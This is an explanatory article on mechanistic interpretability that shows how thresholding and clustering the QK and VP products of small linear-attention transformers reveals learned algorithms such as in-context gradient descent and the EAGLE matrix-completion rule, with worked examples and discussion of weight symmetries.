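# Reading algorithms from the weights of small transformers by making the weights sparse

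## What attention weights are and how they can encode an algorithm

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. What it computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody can tell what the model does by reading them. Small transformers trained on a single mathematical task are easier to study. Some of them solve the task with a procedure that can be written in a line or two, and their weights encode that procedure. One way to find it is to set the small weights to zero, round the others to a few shared values, and use algebra to work out what the resulting weight matrices do.

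This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They also started with toy models. They hoped the approach would eventually help explain safety problems in language models and anticipate new ones.

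### Tokens, layers and heads

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens. In a language model a token is a word or part of a word, but in the mathematical tasks covered here it is usually a short row of numbers, such as one data point. Stacking these rows gives a matrix Z with one row per token.

Each layer of the model computes a correction to Z and adds it to Z. This addition is called the residual connection. A layer whose weights were all zero would pass Z on unchanged, and whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them subtracts it.

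An attention head is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. (Standard transformers also have layers that process each token separately, but the models in this section mostly omit them.) A head has four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K turn each token's row into a query and a key. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score that determines how strongly the first token attends to the second. The value matrix W_V and the output projection W_P determine what a token contributes when another token attends to it. If a layer has several heads, the layer runs them in parallel and adds their contributions.

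These four matrices act only in pairs. Queries and keys affect the computation only through their dot products, so the head's scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the QK product, W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, where the raised T means swapping rows and columns. Similarly, what the head writes depends only on the VP product, W_VP = W_V W_Pᵀ. Elhage and colleagues based their reading of attention heads on this separation between where a head attends and what it writes. The products are also more useful to inspect than the four matrices because many different pairs of matrices multiply to the same product, which is one example of a weight symmetry.

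### The linear-attention layer

With a single head, and without the softmax step described below, a layer computes

Z_new = Z + (Z W_QK Zᵀ ⊙ M) Z W_VP

*Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms* (Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues, 2025) uses this form for a transformer that fills in the hidden part of a matrix. The term Z W_QK Zᵀ is a table of scores with a row and a column for every token. The mask M is a fixed table of ones and zeros, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry, so a zero in M stops one token from attending to another. Z W_VP has one row per token, which holds what that token would contribute. Multiplying the masked scores by these rows gives every token a weighted sum of contributions, and the Z at the front is the residual connection.

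Most language models use softmax attention, which exponentiates each token's scores and divides them by their sum, so that they are positive and add up to one. Linear attention omits that step, so a score can be negative or arbitrarily large. Each entry of the new Z is then a cubic polynomial in the entries of the old Z.

The main reason to study linear attention is that it computes a polynomial, which one can expand and simplify on paper. Mechanisms of this family are also becoming more common in working models, as Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) describes hybrid language models in which linear-attention blocks, more elaborate than the equation above, assemble the query that a softmax layer then uses for a lookup. However, Letey and colleagues show that when the quantity to predict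 is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of the inputs, a reduced linear-attention block learns only the linear component of that function. The rest acts as noise, and no amount of extra training data removes the resulting error.

### Learning a line from examples in the prompt

In-context learning means solving a new problem from examples in the input, without changing the weights. The standard test case is linear regression, which fits a linear function to data points. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) drew a new random linear function for every training prompt and, in most of their experiments, gave the model ten examples of it. Each example was one token, an input joined to its output. The last token, the query, held a new input with a zero in place of the output, and training minimised the squared error of the model's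 prediction of the missing output. Because the function was new every time, the weights could only store a method for getting from the examples to the answer.

Gradient descent is an obvious candidate for the method. In one dimension the function is y = wx, and the task is to find w. Gradient descent starts from a guess, measures the error on the N examples by

L(w) = (1/2N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ)²

and moves w a little way downhill:

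Δw = −(η/N) Σ (w xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ

The learning rate η sets the size of the step.

An attention layer has no w to change, since its own weights are fixed and it can only change the tokens. Changing the tokens is enough, and the rest of this subject grew from that observation. After a step of Δw, the error on example i is (w + Δw)xᵢ − yᵢ, which is the error the old w would have made if the output had been yᵢ − Δw xᵢ. Subtracting Δw xᵢ from each output therefore gives the same errors as changing w.

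### One step of gradient descent by hand

The two data points (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line y = 2x, so the correct output at x = 3 is 6. The three tokens are the rows (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 0). Gradient descent from w = 0 with η = 0.2 first averages the products of input and output, (1·2 + 2·4)/2 = 5, and then moves w to 0.2 · 5 = 1. After one step, the prediction at x = 3 is therefore 1 · 3 = 3, half the correct output.

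Each token has two entries, so the attention head's QK and VP products are both two-by-two matrices. Following the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, we give the QK product a 1 in its top left corner and the VP product −0.1, or −η/N, in its bottom right corner. All their other entries are zero. The mask stops all tokens from attending to the query.

With this QK product, the score between two tokens is simply the product of their inputs. The query attends to (1, 2) with strength 3 · 1 = 3 and to (2, 4) with strength 3 · 2 = 6. With this VP product, a token contributes −0.1 times its output, which is −0.2 for (1, 2) and −0.4 for (2, 4). The weighted sum is

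3 · (−0.2) + 6 · (−0.4) = −3

and the residual connection adds it to the 0 in the query token. A final change of sign, which the model's output matrix can supply, gives 3. That is the gradient-descent prediction.

In the same pass, the layer changes the outputs of the two examples from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, which are the amounts left after subtracting the predictions of the line y = 1·x. A second layer with the same weights therefore takes a second step of gradient descent.

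| Token | Input | Second entry at the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Example | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Query | 3 | 0 | −3 | −4.5 |

The prediction has risen from 3 to 4.5 and is approaching 6. The mask starts to matter in the second layer, because without it the query would attend to its own provisional answer and the prediction would fall to 1.8.

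The pattern is the same for longer inputs. If each input has ten numbers and each output has one, both products are 11-by-11 matrices. The QK product has ten 1s on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and the VP product has a single nonzero entry. The sizes of the nonzero entries are partly arbitrary, because multiplying one product by a constant and dividing the other by the same constant doesn't change the layer's output.

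### What training actually produces

Training does not necessarily find such weights, so von Oswald and colleagues compared a single trained layer with the hand-built one on 10,000 new regression tasks. Their predictions were almost the same, and both layers lost accuracy in the same way on inputs larger than any in training. After correcting for the arbitrary scale, the team found that the trained products visibly matched the constructed ones. A layer built from the average of the two sets of products performed just as well. These results are very direct evidence that training can find the hand-built solution for a single layer.

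Models with more layers match gradient descent less closely. The trained five-layer models outperformed five steps of plain gradient descent. A variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at every step matched the models much better, but averaging the weights after the same simple correction for scale now increased the error.

Training can also produce procedures other than gradient descent. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, trained a two-layer linear-attention model with layer normalisation, a step that divides each token's numbers by their spread. The exact formula for the best-fitting line divides by the variance of the inputs, and normalisation can perform that division. In two of ten training runs, the correlation between the model's normalising factor and the required one was above 0.9, a sign that the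 model was using the formula. In the most accurate run the correlation was only 0.51, and Hagiwara concludes that some other construction must exist. The same architecture trained on the same task can evidently learn different algorithms, so low error is not enough to identify which one a model uses.

### From a trained matrix to a readable one

A trained matrix rarely looks as tidy as the ones above. Training starts from random numbers, and little pushes a useless weight all the way to zero, because shrinking it from 0.01 to zero hardly changes the squared error. In the regression model with ten-number inputs, the two products hold 242 entries, of which the construction needs eleven. The other 231 typically end up small but nonzero, and a model with several layers has several times as many. Hagiwara added a penalty intended to drive superfluous input and output weights to zero, but the minor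 weights still did not reach it. The matrix alone does not show whether an entry of 0.02 is left over from training or is a correction the model relies on.

Sparsification sets the weights judged unimportant to exactly zero. Usually, an entry counts as unimportant if its magnitude is below a threshold τ. The remaining entries often cluster around a few numbers, and replacing each cluster with one number leaves a matrix with only a few distinct values, called levels, including zero. The hand-built QK product has two levels, 0 and 1. The reduced model is the trained model run with its simplified matrices in place of the originals.

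Reducing a model's weights to a few numbers makes its algorithm easier to find, but the algorithm can still be hard to recognise. In an early example, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, trained linear-attention models to predict the next state of a simple dynamical system. The products of the trained weight matrices had a clear block structure, so the team replaced each block with an identity matrix multiplied by the average of the block's diagonal. This left 16 numbers per head instead of 3,200, and the test error of a six-layer model stayed practically the same. However, they found the formula convoluted and could not connect it exactly to the algorithm their theory predicted. They instead used probes, which are linear models trained to recover a chosen quantity from the network's internal states.

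The full procedure is close to the one Lutz and colleagues followed. The researcher first computes the QK and VP products of every head, then sets all entries smaller than a chosen threshold to zero and replaces the rest with a few shared values. They run the reduced model on new data to confirm that it still works. Next, they substitute the simplified matrices into the layer equation and simplify it to get the update rule, a formula for what one layer does to its input. Finally, they compare the rule with the trained model layer by layer, because two different algorithms can give the same final answers.

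### Sparse weights and sparse attention patterns

In research on attention, "sparse" can describe either a model's weights or its attention patterns. Sparsification sets some weights to zero, and they stay zero whatever the input. Some researchers instead make the weights sparse during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports on language models trained this way, in which most weights are zero. An attention pattern is the table of scores between tokens, which the model recomputes for each input. Sparse weights do not imply a sparse pattern. In the worked example, the QK product has only one nonzero entry out of four, yet every token attends to both data points, and new data points would change all the scores without changing any weight.

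Attention patterns can also be sparse when the weights are not. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took existing language models of up to 7 billion parameters and added a gate between every pair of tokens, which opens or closes depending on the query and the key. They then trained the models further, penalising open gates while holding the prediction error close to its original level. On average, 0.22% of the possible connections between tokens stayed active in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and 0.44% in the larger OLMo-7B. The sparse pattern shows which tokens exchange information on a given input, but the formula that produces it can remain spread over matrices full of nonzero numbers, because the training doesn't push individual weights to zero.

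## A complete extraction: a matrix-completion solver read from a linear transformer

Lutz and colleagues completed this procedure on trained linear transformers, extracting a short update rule and proving that it converges. They named the rule EAGLE, for Emergent Algorithm for Global Low-rank Estimation. Von Oswald and colleagues had already found the same formula in regression models and interpreted it differently, so researchers can still disagree about what an algorithm does after they know its formula.

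### A matrix with a missing corner

The model's task is to fill in one corner of a matrix. Lutz and colleagues divide a 20-by-20 matrix X into four blocks and replace the bottom-right block, D, with zeros.

| First 18 columns | Last 2 columns |
|---|---|
| A (18 × 18) | C (18 × 2) |
| B (2 × 18) | D (2 × 2, hidden) |

The other three blocks determine D because X has low rank. The rank of a matrix is its number of independent rows, and here both X and its block A have rank 10. Each of the bottom two rows is therefore a weighted sum of the rows above. If W holds the weights, then B = WA, and the same weights give the missing block, D = WC. In the smallest case, where each block is a single number, the rows (2, 6) and (3, ?) must be proportional, so the weight is 3/2 and the missing number is 9.

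In general, D = BA⁺C, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, the closest substitute for an inverse when A has no exact one. Statisticians call this the Nyström approximation. Linear regression is the special case in which D is one number. The rows of A are then the inputs, C holds their outputs, B is the query's input and D is the missing output. Each row of the matrix is one token, as in the regression prompts above.

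Inverting a matrix requires division, which a linear-attention layer cannot do. A model that solves the task must therefore approximate the effect of A⁺ by repeated multiplication.

The team generated data by multiplying two random matrices with ten columns each, which guarantees rank 10. Each column had 0.7 times the variance of the one before, so the products stretch some directions far more than others, with condition numbers around 1,000. Half the time, they also added noise with a variance of 0.01.

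The models had only linear-attention layers, and the mask stopped every row from attending to the bottom two. Training ran for 20,000 steps on batches of 1,024 new matrices, about 20 million in all, and minimised the squared error on D. Nothing in the training signal referred to W, inverses or conditioning. The loss occasionally spiked, which Lutz and colleagues attribute to matrices in which A was unusually large.

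### From 1,600 weights to three numbers

The models began with eight heads per layer, but cutting the number to one barely changed the test error. This left four 20-by-20 weight matrices in each layer, or 1,600 numbers. The team formed the QK and VP products and set every entry below 1.5 times the matrix's mean magnitude to zero. They chose 1.5 by trial and did not tune it further. Finally, after checking how much the simplification changed the predictions, they clustered the entries of the QK product into two values and those of the VP product into three.

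Both products turned out to be nearly diagonal:

W_QK ≈ diag(α₁, …, α₁, 0, 0)

W_VP ≈ diag(α₂, …, α₂, α₃, α₃)

α₁ and α₂ each fill the first 18 places on the diagonal, and α₃ fills the last two. So the score between two rows is α₁ times the dot product of their first 18 entries. A row that receives attention contributes a copy of itself, with its first 18 entries multiplied by α₂ and its last two by α₃.

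| Stage | Numbers per layer |
|---|---|
| Four weight matrices of one head | 1,600 |
| Two products | 800 |
| Nonzero entries in the simplified products | 38 |
| Distinct nonzero values | 3 |
| Combinations that affect the output | 2 |

The last line reflects the arbitrary scale of the two products, which means that only α₁α₂ and α₁α₃ have any effect. The same diagonals appeared when the team aligned the arbitrary signs of the products from ten training runs and averaged them. Training on noisy data gave nearly the same pattern.

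### Multiplying out the blocks

The layer equation now reduces to a few lines of algebra. The simplified QK product ignores the last two columns of Z, so the table of scores is

| Attending rows | Score with the top 18 rows | Score with the bottom 2 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Top 18 | α₁AAᵀ | masked |
| Bottom 2 | α₁BAᵀ | masked |

The contributions of the top 18 rows are α₂A in the first 18 columns and α₃C in the last two. Multiplying scores by contributions and adding the old Z gives the new value of each block. Training produces an α₁ whose sign is opposite to that of α₂ and α₃, so it is convenient to write p = −α₁α₂ and q = −α₁α₃, both positive:

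A_new = A − p AAᵀA

B_new = B − p BAᵀA

C_new = C − q AAᵀC

D_new = D − q BAᵀC

The hand-built gradient-descent layer from the previous section is the case p = 0, in which the inputs A and B never change. Training on this task gives a nonzero p, and most of the rule's speed comes from the first two lines.

The rule fills in D because it keeps D − WC constant while the layers reduce C to zero. The first two lines multiply A and B on the right by the same matrix, I − pAᵀA, where I is the identity, so the relation B = WA holds with the same W at every layer. It follows that BAᵀC = WAAᵀC, so the amount subtracted from D is W times the amount subtracted from C, and D − WC doesn't change. Because D starts at zero, D − WC starts out equal to minus the answer. Once C reaches zero, D itself equals minus the answer.

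The reversed sign is unavoidable with these products because the same number q multiplies both updates and must be positive for C to shrink. A final negation corrects the sign, as in the hand-built layer. (Lutz and colleagues subtract from D in their listing of the algorithm but add to it in their convergence proof. The two versions differ only in the sign of D.) Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, also take the negative of the last entry as the prediction and note that linear transformers predict the negative more easily.

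### The scaling law

At this point the rule still has two numbers per layer, p and q. Lutz and colleagues removed them by comparing them with the norm ‖A‖, the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. Across layers, p‖A‖² stayed at about 1 and q‖A‖² at about 1.9. The paper calls these constants η and γ, so p = η/‖A‖² and q = γ/‖A‖².

The step sizes follow this pattern because the correction AAᵀA is cubic in A. If one layer shrinks A to two thirds of its size, the next correction shrinks to 8/27 of its size, and p has to grow by a factor of 9/4 to keep the same effect relative to A. Weights fixed in advance can supply this growth as long as A shrinks by a predictable amount at each layer. Two constants then describe the whole network, however many layers it has.

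Lutz and colleagues tested one part of this simplification separately by fixing the ratio of the two step sizes at 1.92 in all layers. The squared prediction error, averaged over ten training runs, was 3.5 × 10⁻⁴. Their baseline was about 10⁻³, which is apparently the trained transformer's own error on the task. If so, fixing the ratio changes the predictions by less than the model's existing error.

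### A worked example

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions. The largest is the norm, and the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero one. EAGLE leaves the directions alone and changes only the factors. A singular value σ becomes

σ_new = σ (1 − ησ²/‖A‖²)

Suppose A has singular values 1 and 0.1, so that κ = 10, and take η = 1/3 and γ = 1. The first step multiplies the larger value by 2/3 and the smaller by 0.9967, giving 0.667 and 0.0997, so their ratio falls to 6.7. The same step removes a fraction σ²/‖A‖² of C's component in each direction, which is all of it in the strong direction but only 1% in the weak one. The rest of the answer can be computed only once the two singular values are closer together.

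| After step | κ of A | Share of the weak component left in C | Same share if A never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6.7 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0.968 | 0.980 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.920 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.821 | 0.961 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.636 | 0.951 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.360 | 0.941 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.103 | 0.932 |
| 8 | 1.002 | 0.007 | 0.923 |
| 9 | 1.000004 | 0.00002 | 0.914 |

The last column shows plain gradient descent with the same γ. It removes 1% of the weak component at every step and would need about 495 steps to get where EAGLE is after eight. The two methods perform similarly for the first three or four steps, because EAGLE is mostly improving A. EAGLE's predictions improve suddenly once κ is near 1.

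### How closely the rule matches the model

Lutz and colleagues compared the rule with the transformer after every layer, using the whole matrix Z, not only the predicted corner. The mean squared difference per entry, averaged over ten training runs, was 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ after the first layer, 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ after the second, 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ after the third and 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after the fourth.

These differences are small in absolute terms, but their importance depends on the size of the entries. With the published recipe for the data, the entries of a fresh matrix have a mean square of about 0.1, so a difference of 5.3 × 10⁻⁴ is around half a per cent of that. The rule shrinks A, B and C from layer to layer, so the same absolute difference is larger relative to the entries in later layers.

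### The convergence theorem

The proof covers the extracted rule with η = 1/3 and γ = 1, the constants of the worked example. It shows that the number of steps needed to bring the error below ε grows as

log κ + log log(1/ε)

with the sizes of W and C also entering inside the double logarithm. The two terms correspond to two phases, both visible in the table. While κ is large, each step divides it by almost 1.5. Once it is near 1, each step roughly squares the remaining excess, so that 0.04 becomes 0.002 and then 0.000004. This happens because, at η = 1/3, the formula for σ_new levels off exactly at the largest singular value, and values slightly below the largest end up almost level with it.

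The appendix gives the length of the first phase as about 1.2 log κ steps, which is too low. With these constants, each step divides κ by at most 1.5, so the phase takes roughly 2.5 log κ steps. The correction doesn't affect the theorem, which states only that the growth is logarithmic.

When run as a program without the transformer, EAGLE needed about a hundredth as many iterations as the conjugate gradient method, a standard solver, on matrices with κ = 10⁴. But each iteration took hundreds of times as much arithmetic on the 240-by-240 blocks in these tests, because EAGLE multiplies whole matrices together, whereas conjugate gradients multiplies a matrix by a vector. A direct solver does about as much work in total as EAGLE does in one iteration, whatever the condition number. The centralised version is therefore more interesting as a description of what training produced than as a replacement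 for existing software.

### Where the published rule and the trained model part ways

The theorem uses η = 1/3 and γ = 1, but the trained weights gave about 1 and 1.9. Parts of the appendix move a factor of 1/3 into the norm term and write the theorem's constants as 1 and 3, but this difference in notation doesn't explain the discrepancy. Putting the fitted constants into the published algorithm would break it. With η = 1, the largest singular value becomes σ(1 − 1) = 0 after one step. With γ = 1.9, the matching component of C becomes −0.9 times its original value, and no later step can correct it because A now has no component in that direction.

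The explanation is that the published algorithm computes ‖A‖ for each input, which the transformer cannot do because its weights are fixed and dividing by a norm is not a polynomial operation. Lutz and colleagues found that the weights are instead tuned to the largest norm typically seen in a training batch. Most matrices have a smaller norm, and their effective constants fall with the square of its ratio to this reference norm. A matrix with 58% of the reference norm has an effective η of 1/3, as in the theorem, and an effective γ of 0.63.

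That accounts for only part of the gap, because the ratio of γ to η does not depend on the norm, yet it is 1.9 in the model and 3 in the theorem. This difference seems to matter little in practice. The algorithm performed about as well when the team varied the ratio between a fifth and twice its usual value, and when they scaled both constants together over that range.

Training also selects a step size differently from a convergence proof. As von Oswald and colleagues pointed out, it finds the one that gives the lowest average loss for a fixed number of steps. With η = 1/3, four layers can reduce the condition number by at most a factor of five, which is not much when it starts at 1,000. A larger η shrinks the big singular values faster. It also makes the final stage of convergence less clean, but a shallow model never reaches that stage. The earlier regression models are consistent with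 this. Multiplying the fitted step sizes von Oswald and colleagues report by the largest eigenvalues they measured (an eigenvalue here is a squared singular value) gives 0.82, 0.76, 0.61 and 0.50 for four task distributions, all above 1/3.

The fixed norm has a more serious consequence for matrices larger than the reference. If the norm of A exceeds the reference by more than about 3%, γσ² is greater than 2 on the model's scale, and the layer increases the strongest component of C instead of reducing it. At twice the reference norm, a single layer multiplies that component by −6.6. This agrees with the team's explanation of the spikes in the training loss. EAGLE, the published algorithm, avoids the problem by rescaling every input. It therefore improves on what the model does, and the convergence theorem does not guarantee that the transformer converges.

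### Splitting the matrix between machines

Lutz and colleagues also trained the same kind of model under two restrictions to see whether the rule would change. In the first, the columns of A and B are divided among several machines, and each machine has its own copy of C and D. Each machine corresponds to one attention head, whose queries and keys use only that machine's data. They did not restrict what the VP product could send to the other machines.

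The trained products again consisted of scaled identity blocks, with the same form as before within each machine. Between machines, the VP product passed on only the updates to C and D, with the same factor as the local update, and the blocks that could have transmitted A and B were empty. In the runs with three machines, this was 40 numbers per machine per round. Every machine therefore runs the four-line rule on its own data, and the results for C and D are averaged over machines. The layer-by-layer differences between the rule and the model were at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, smaller than in the unrestricted case.

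This version converges more slowly because each machine can only improve the conditioning of its own block. A second theorem gives a number of steps that grows as log κ_max + (1/α) log(1/ε), where κ_max is the worst condition number on any machine. The diversity index α measures how well the machines jointly cover the direction they cover worst. By the paper's definition, α is 1 if every machine's columns span the whole space and 1/M if M machines hold perpendicular parts of it, but the paper gives 1 for the perpendicular case. In tests with up to eight machines and little overlap between them, EAGLE reached an error of 0.01 within 15 rounds. Gradient descent, which sends equally long messages, took 10 to 100 times as many rounds.

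### When the important block is not sparse

The second restriction makes thresholding useless. The query and key matrices have only five columns, so the QK product has rank at most 5. It therefore cannot contain the leading block found in the unrestricted model, a multiple of the 18-by-18 identity, which has rank 18. Training instead produces a block full of nonzero entries, and setting the small ones to zero would damage the matrix without revealing anything.

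The larger structure was still readable. The blocks that would mix the first 18 columns with the last two had vanished, and the last two diagonal entries of the VP product were equal, as before. Lutz and colleagues examined properties of the dense block that do not depend on individual entries. Its numerical rank was 5. The leading blocks of the QK and VP products were similar up to sign after rescaling, with a relative difference of 0.28. The eigenvalues and the distribution of entries matched those of SSᵀ, where S is a random matrix with five perpendicular columns of length one.

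A matrix of the form SSᵀ is a projection that keeps the part of a vector lying in a five-dimensional subspace and discards the rest. Numerical analysts call S a sketch and use it to replace a large matrix with a smaller one that preserves much of its structure. Substituting SSᵀ into the layer equation gives the same four updates, with AS and BS in place of A and B wherever the rule computes a correction, and a final multiplication by Sᵀ to return to 18 columns. Each layer improves A within its own subspace, and over many layers the subspaces cover all directions. Averaged over ten training runs, the block was close to a multiple of the identity, as expected if the subspaces are random.

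The rule and the model differed by at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ here, the closest match of the three settings. The match is less impressive because the rule keeps a whole matrix S for each layer, where the unrestricted version has a single number. The term "random" is also imprecise, because the convergence argument assumes independent sketches, whereas S is fixed after training and every input passes through the same subspaces in the same order. The projection also seems to be approximate, since two blocks that should be identical have a relative difference of 0.28.

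Sketching makes each iteration faster but increases the number of iterations in proportion to n/r, which is 18/5 here, where r is the number of columns in the sketch. On problems with 240 columns, reducing the sketch from 240 columns to 30 cut the time per iteration from 21 to 5 milliseconds. With eight times as many iterations, the total time would go up.

### Gradient descent or Newton-Schulz?

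When D is a single number, EAGLE is the same rule as von Oswald and colleagues' GD⁺⁺, a variant of gradient descent that transforms the inputs at every step. They interpreted the transformation as a correction for curvature. This is usually called preconditioning, which means changing a problem's coordinates so that gradient descent makes similar progress in every direction. Vladymyrov and colleagues took the same view and proved that GD⁺⁺ can reach accuracy ε in a number of steps of order log κ + log log(1/ε), the rate that Lutz and colleagues later proved for EAGLE. On this point, Lutz and colleagues add evidence that training arrives at suitable parameters, including under the two restrictions.

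Lutz and colleagues object to the name on several grounds. Gradient descent searches for a parameter, here W, whereas the transformer only maps data to data and never received any information about W. They also argue that the older account treats conditioning as a separate stage before a gradient step, while the trained model does both continuously. Finally, they point to a classical method. With η = 1/3, and with A rescaled to norm 1 after each step, the first line of the rule becomes

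A_new = ½ (3I − AAᵀ) A

This is the Newton-Schulz iteration, which uses only multiplication and addition. They conclude that the algorithm works mainly by implicit matrix inversion.

The second objection is the weakest, because both earlier papers define GD⁺⁺ so that a single layer changes the inputs and the outputs together. The comparison with Newton-Schulz is sound, but the iteration above drives all nonzero singular values to 1 and does not compute an inverse. The iteration that does is M_new = 2M − MSM, where S is the matrix to invert. EAGLE never forms an inverse as a matrix. The effect of the inverse builds up in D as the layers empty C. The correspondence is also exact only for η = 1/3, which is not the value in the trained weights.

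The objection about parameters does not settle the matter either. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that in any linear transformer given regression data, whatever its weights, the query's output entry at each layer is a linear function of the query's input. Even an untrained model therefore has an implicit weight vector, so the vector's existence is not evidence of what training found. The gradient-descent reading also does not require the model to store a weight vector, as the hand-built layer showed. A lemma in *Context Collapse* (2026) establishes the same for preconditioned gradient descent in linear transformers with sparse parameters.

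The best argument for the older name comes from the appendix of Lutz and colleagues' own paper. They trained a modified transformer, with extra bias terms in its queries, to output W instead of D, and extracted this rule:

W_new = W − q (WA − B) Aᵀ

A and B change from layer to layer as before. The term (WA − B)Aᵀ is the gradient of the squared error ½‖WA − B‖². Lutz and colleagues note that multiplying the current W by the original C gives the same prediction as EAGLE at every layer. The formulas in their convergence proof also imply that the gradient for the current A and B equals the gradient for the original A and B, multiplied by a matrix that the conditioning updates have built up so far, so this is preconditioned gradient descent. At η = 1/3, the updates that build the preconditioner are Newton-Schulz steps, apart from the rescaling.

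So the two names describe different parts of one formula, and no experiment on the model could decide between them. The evidence does exclude plain gradient descent, which leaves A unchanged and needs far more steps. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports a similar result for larger models with standard attention. A 12-layer model based on GPT-2 improved from layer to layer at the rate of an iterative Newton method, which is exponentially faster than gradient descent. This speed doesn't favour either name, since the preconditioned method can be just as fast.

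The Boston University group has since moved closer to the older vocabulary. In April 2026, *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) still contrasted the 2025 mechanism with the "parametric perspectives" of earlier work. By November, *A Transformer-Derived Iterative Preconditioner* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) described a related update as a "preconditioning primitive". The group found this update in a softmax model trained to solve linear systems, where the median condition number of the table of dot products between examples fell from roughly 3,000 to below 10 at the best layer. They then developed it into a standalone preconditioner, which prepares a linear system for the conjugate gradient method and involves no gradient descent on a hidden parameter.

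## Choosing which matrices to simplify, and in what basis

Training adjusted the four matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_P, but Lutz and colleagues thresholded their products, QK and VP. The separate matrices contain a large arbitrary part, so setting their small entries to zero can ruin a model even when its products are perfectly sparse. Forming the products removes most of this arbitrariness, but whether the products look sparse still depends on the basis, meaning the axes along which the model's numbers are measured.

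### Products and factors

Take any invertible matrix M, and replace W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K (M⁻¹)ᵀ. In the product, M meets its own inverse and cancels:

W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Every score stays the same, so minimizing the prediction error does not favor any particular M. The same holds between W_V and W_P.

In a two-by-two example, W_Q = diag(2, 1) and W_K is the identity, so the QK product is diag(2, 1). If M is a rotation by 30 degrees, the product doesn't change, but every entry of both factors becomes nonzero. The last column shows the result of zeroing every factor entry smaller than 0.6 in magnitude.

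| Matrix | Rows after the rotation | Rows after thresholding the factors |
|---|---|---|
| W_Q | (1.73, −1), (0.5, 0.87) | (1.73, −1), (0, 0.87) |
| W_K | (0.87, −0.5), (0.5, 0.87) | (0.87, 0), (0, 0.87) |
| W_QK | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (1.5, −0.87), (0, 0.75) |

The first coordinate of one token now interacts with the second coordinate of another, which never happened in the original model. This false interaction is stronger than the true one between second coordinates. Applying the same threshold to the product would have removed nothing.

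Factors can also contain large entries that have no effect on their product. If W_Q = diag(1, 0) and W_K = diag(1, 5), the product is diag(1, 0), because the zero in W_Q multiplies the 5. A magnitude threshold applied to the factors would keep the 5 because it is their largest entry.

Ranking weights by their gradients instead of their size has the same problem. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers the simplest choice of M, which multiplies a head's query weights by a constant and divides its key weights by the same constant. The scores stay the same, but the two gradients scale in opposite directions, so the ranking of heads by gradient size can change.

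The products fully determine the function of a softmax attention layer. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that if the heads of each layer have distinct QK products, two layers that compute the same function must have the same products, up to the order of the heads. If the products also have the highest rank that the width of the factors allows, the factors can differ only by invertible matrices like M. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) extends this to models in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, where those heads must also share the same M.

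In the matrix-completion model, the products had fewer entries than their factors, but in language models they usually have more. A head in GPT-2 Small has 98,304 query and key weights, while its QK product has 589,824 entries. The product is still the right thing to interpret, but because its rank is at most 64, it can't be a nonzero multiple of the full identity matrix.

### What stays arbitrary in the products

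Two training runs can still produce different products for the same linear-attention layer. The table lists the changes that do not affect the layer's output, assuming all heads use the same mask.

| Change to the products | How to fix it before comparing runs | Also harmless with softmax? |
|---|---|---|
| Flip the sign of both | Make the largest QK entries positive | No |
| Multiply one by a constant and divide the other by it | Scale the QK product to a standard size and move the factor into the VP product | No |
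| Reorder the heads | Match each head to the most similar head in the other run | Yes |
| Mix the heads with one another | Remove surplus heads, or compare update rules | No |
| Exchange what a head compares and what it copies | Compare update rules | No |

The sign matters most when averaging runs. If half the runs learn diag(1, 1) and the other half diag(−1, −1), their average is zero, even though they all learned the same algorithm. To prevent this, Lutz and colleagues made the large QK entries positive and the large VP entries negative. In their simplified model, dividing the QK product by α₁ and multiplying the VP product by α₁ fixes both sign and scale. The VP diagonal then contains −p and −q, the step sizes of the update rule.

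Heads are numbered arbitrarily, but the numbering can make two models appear to agree. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, compared an ordinary model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero, both trained to predict the next step of a short formal proof. The heads selected as important in the two models overlapped heavily when a fixed rule broke ties between equally scored heads, but much less when ties were broken at random. Coarser comparisons were more robust. Ranking training conditions by the size of the extracted subnetwork gave the same order whether each head's queries and keys counted as one part or two.

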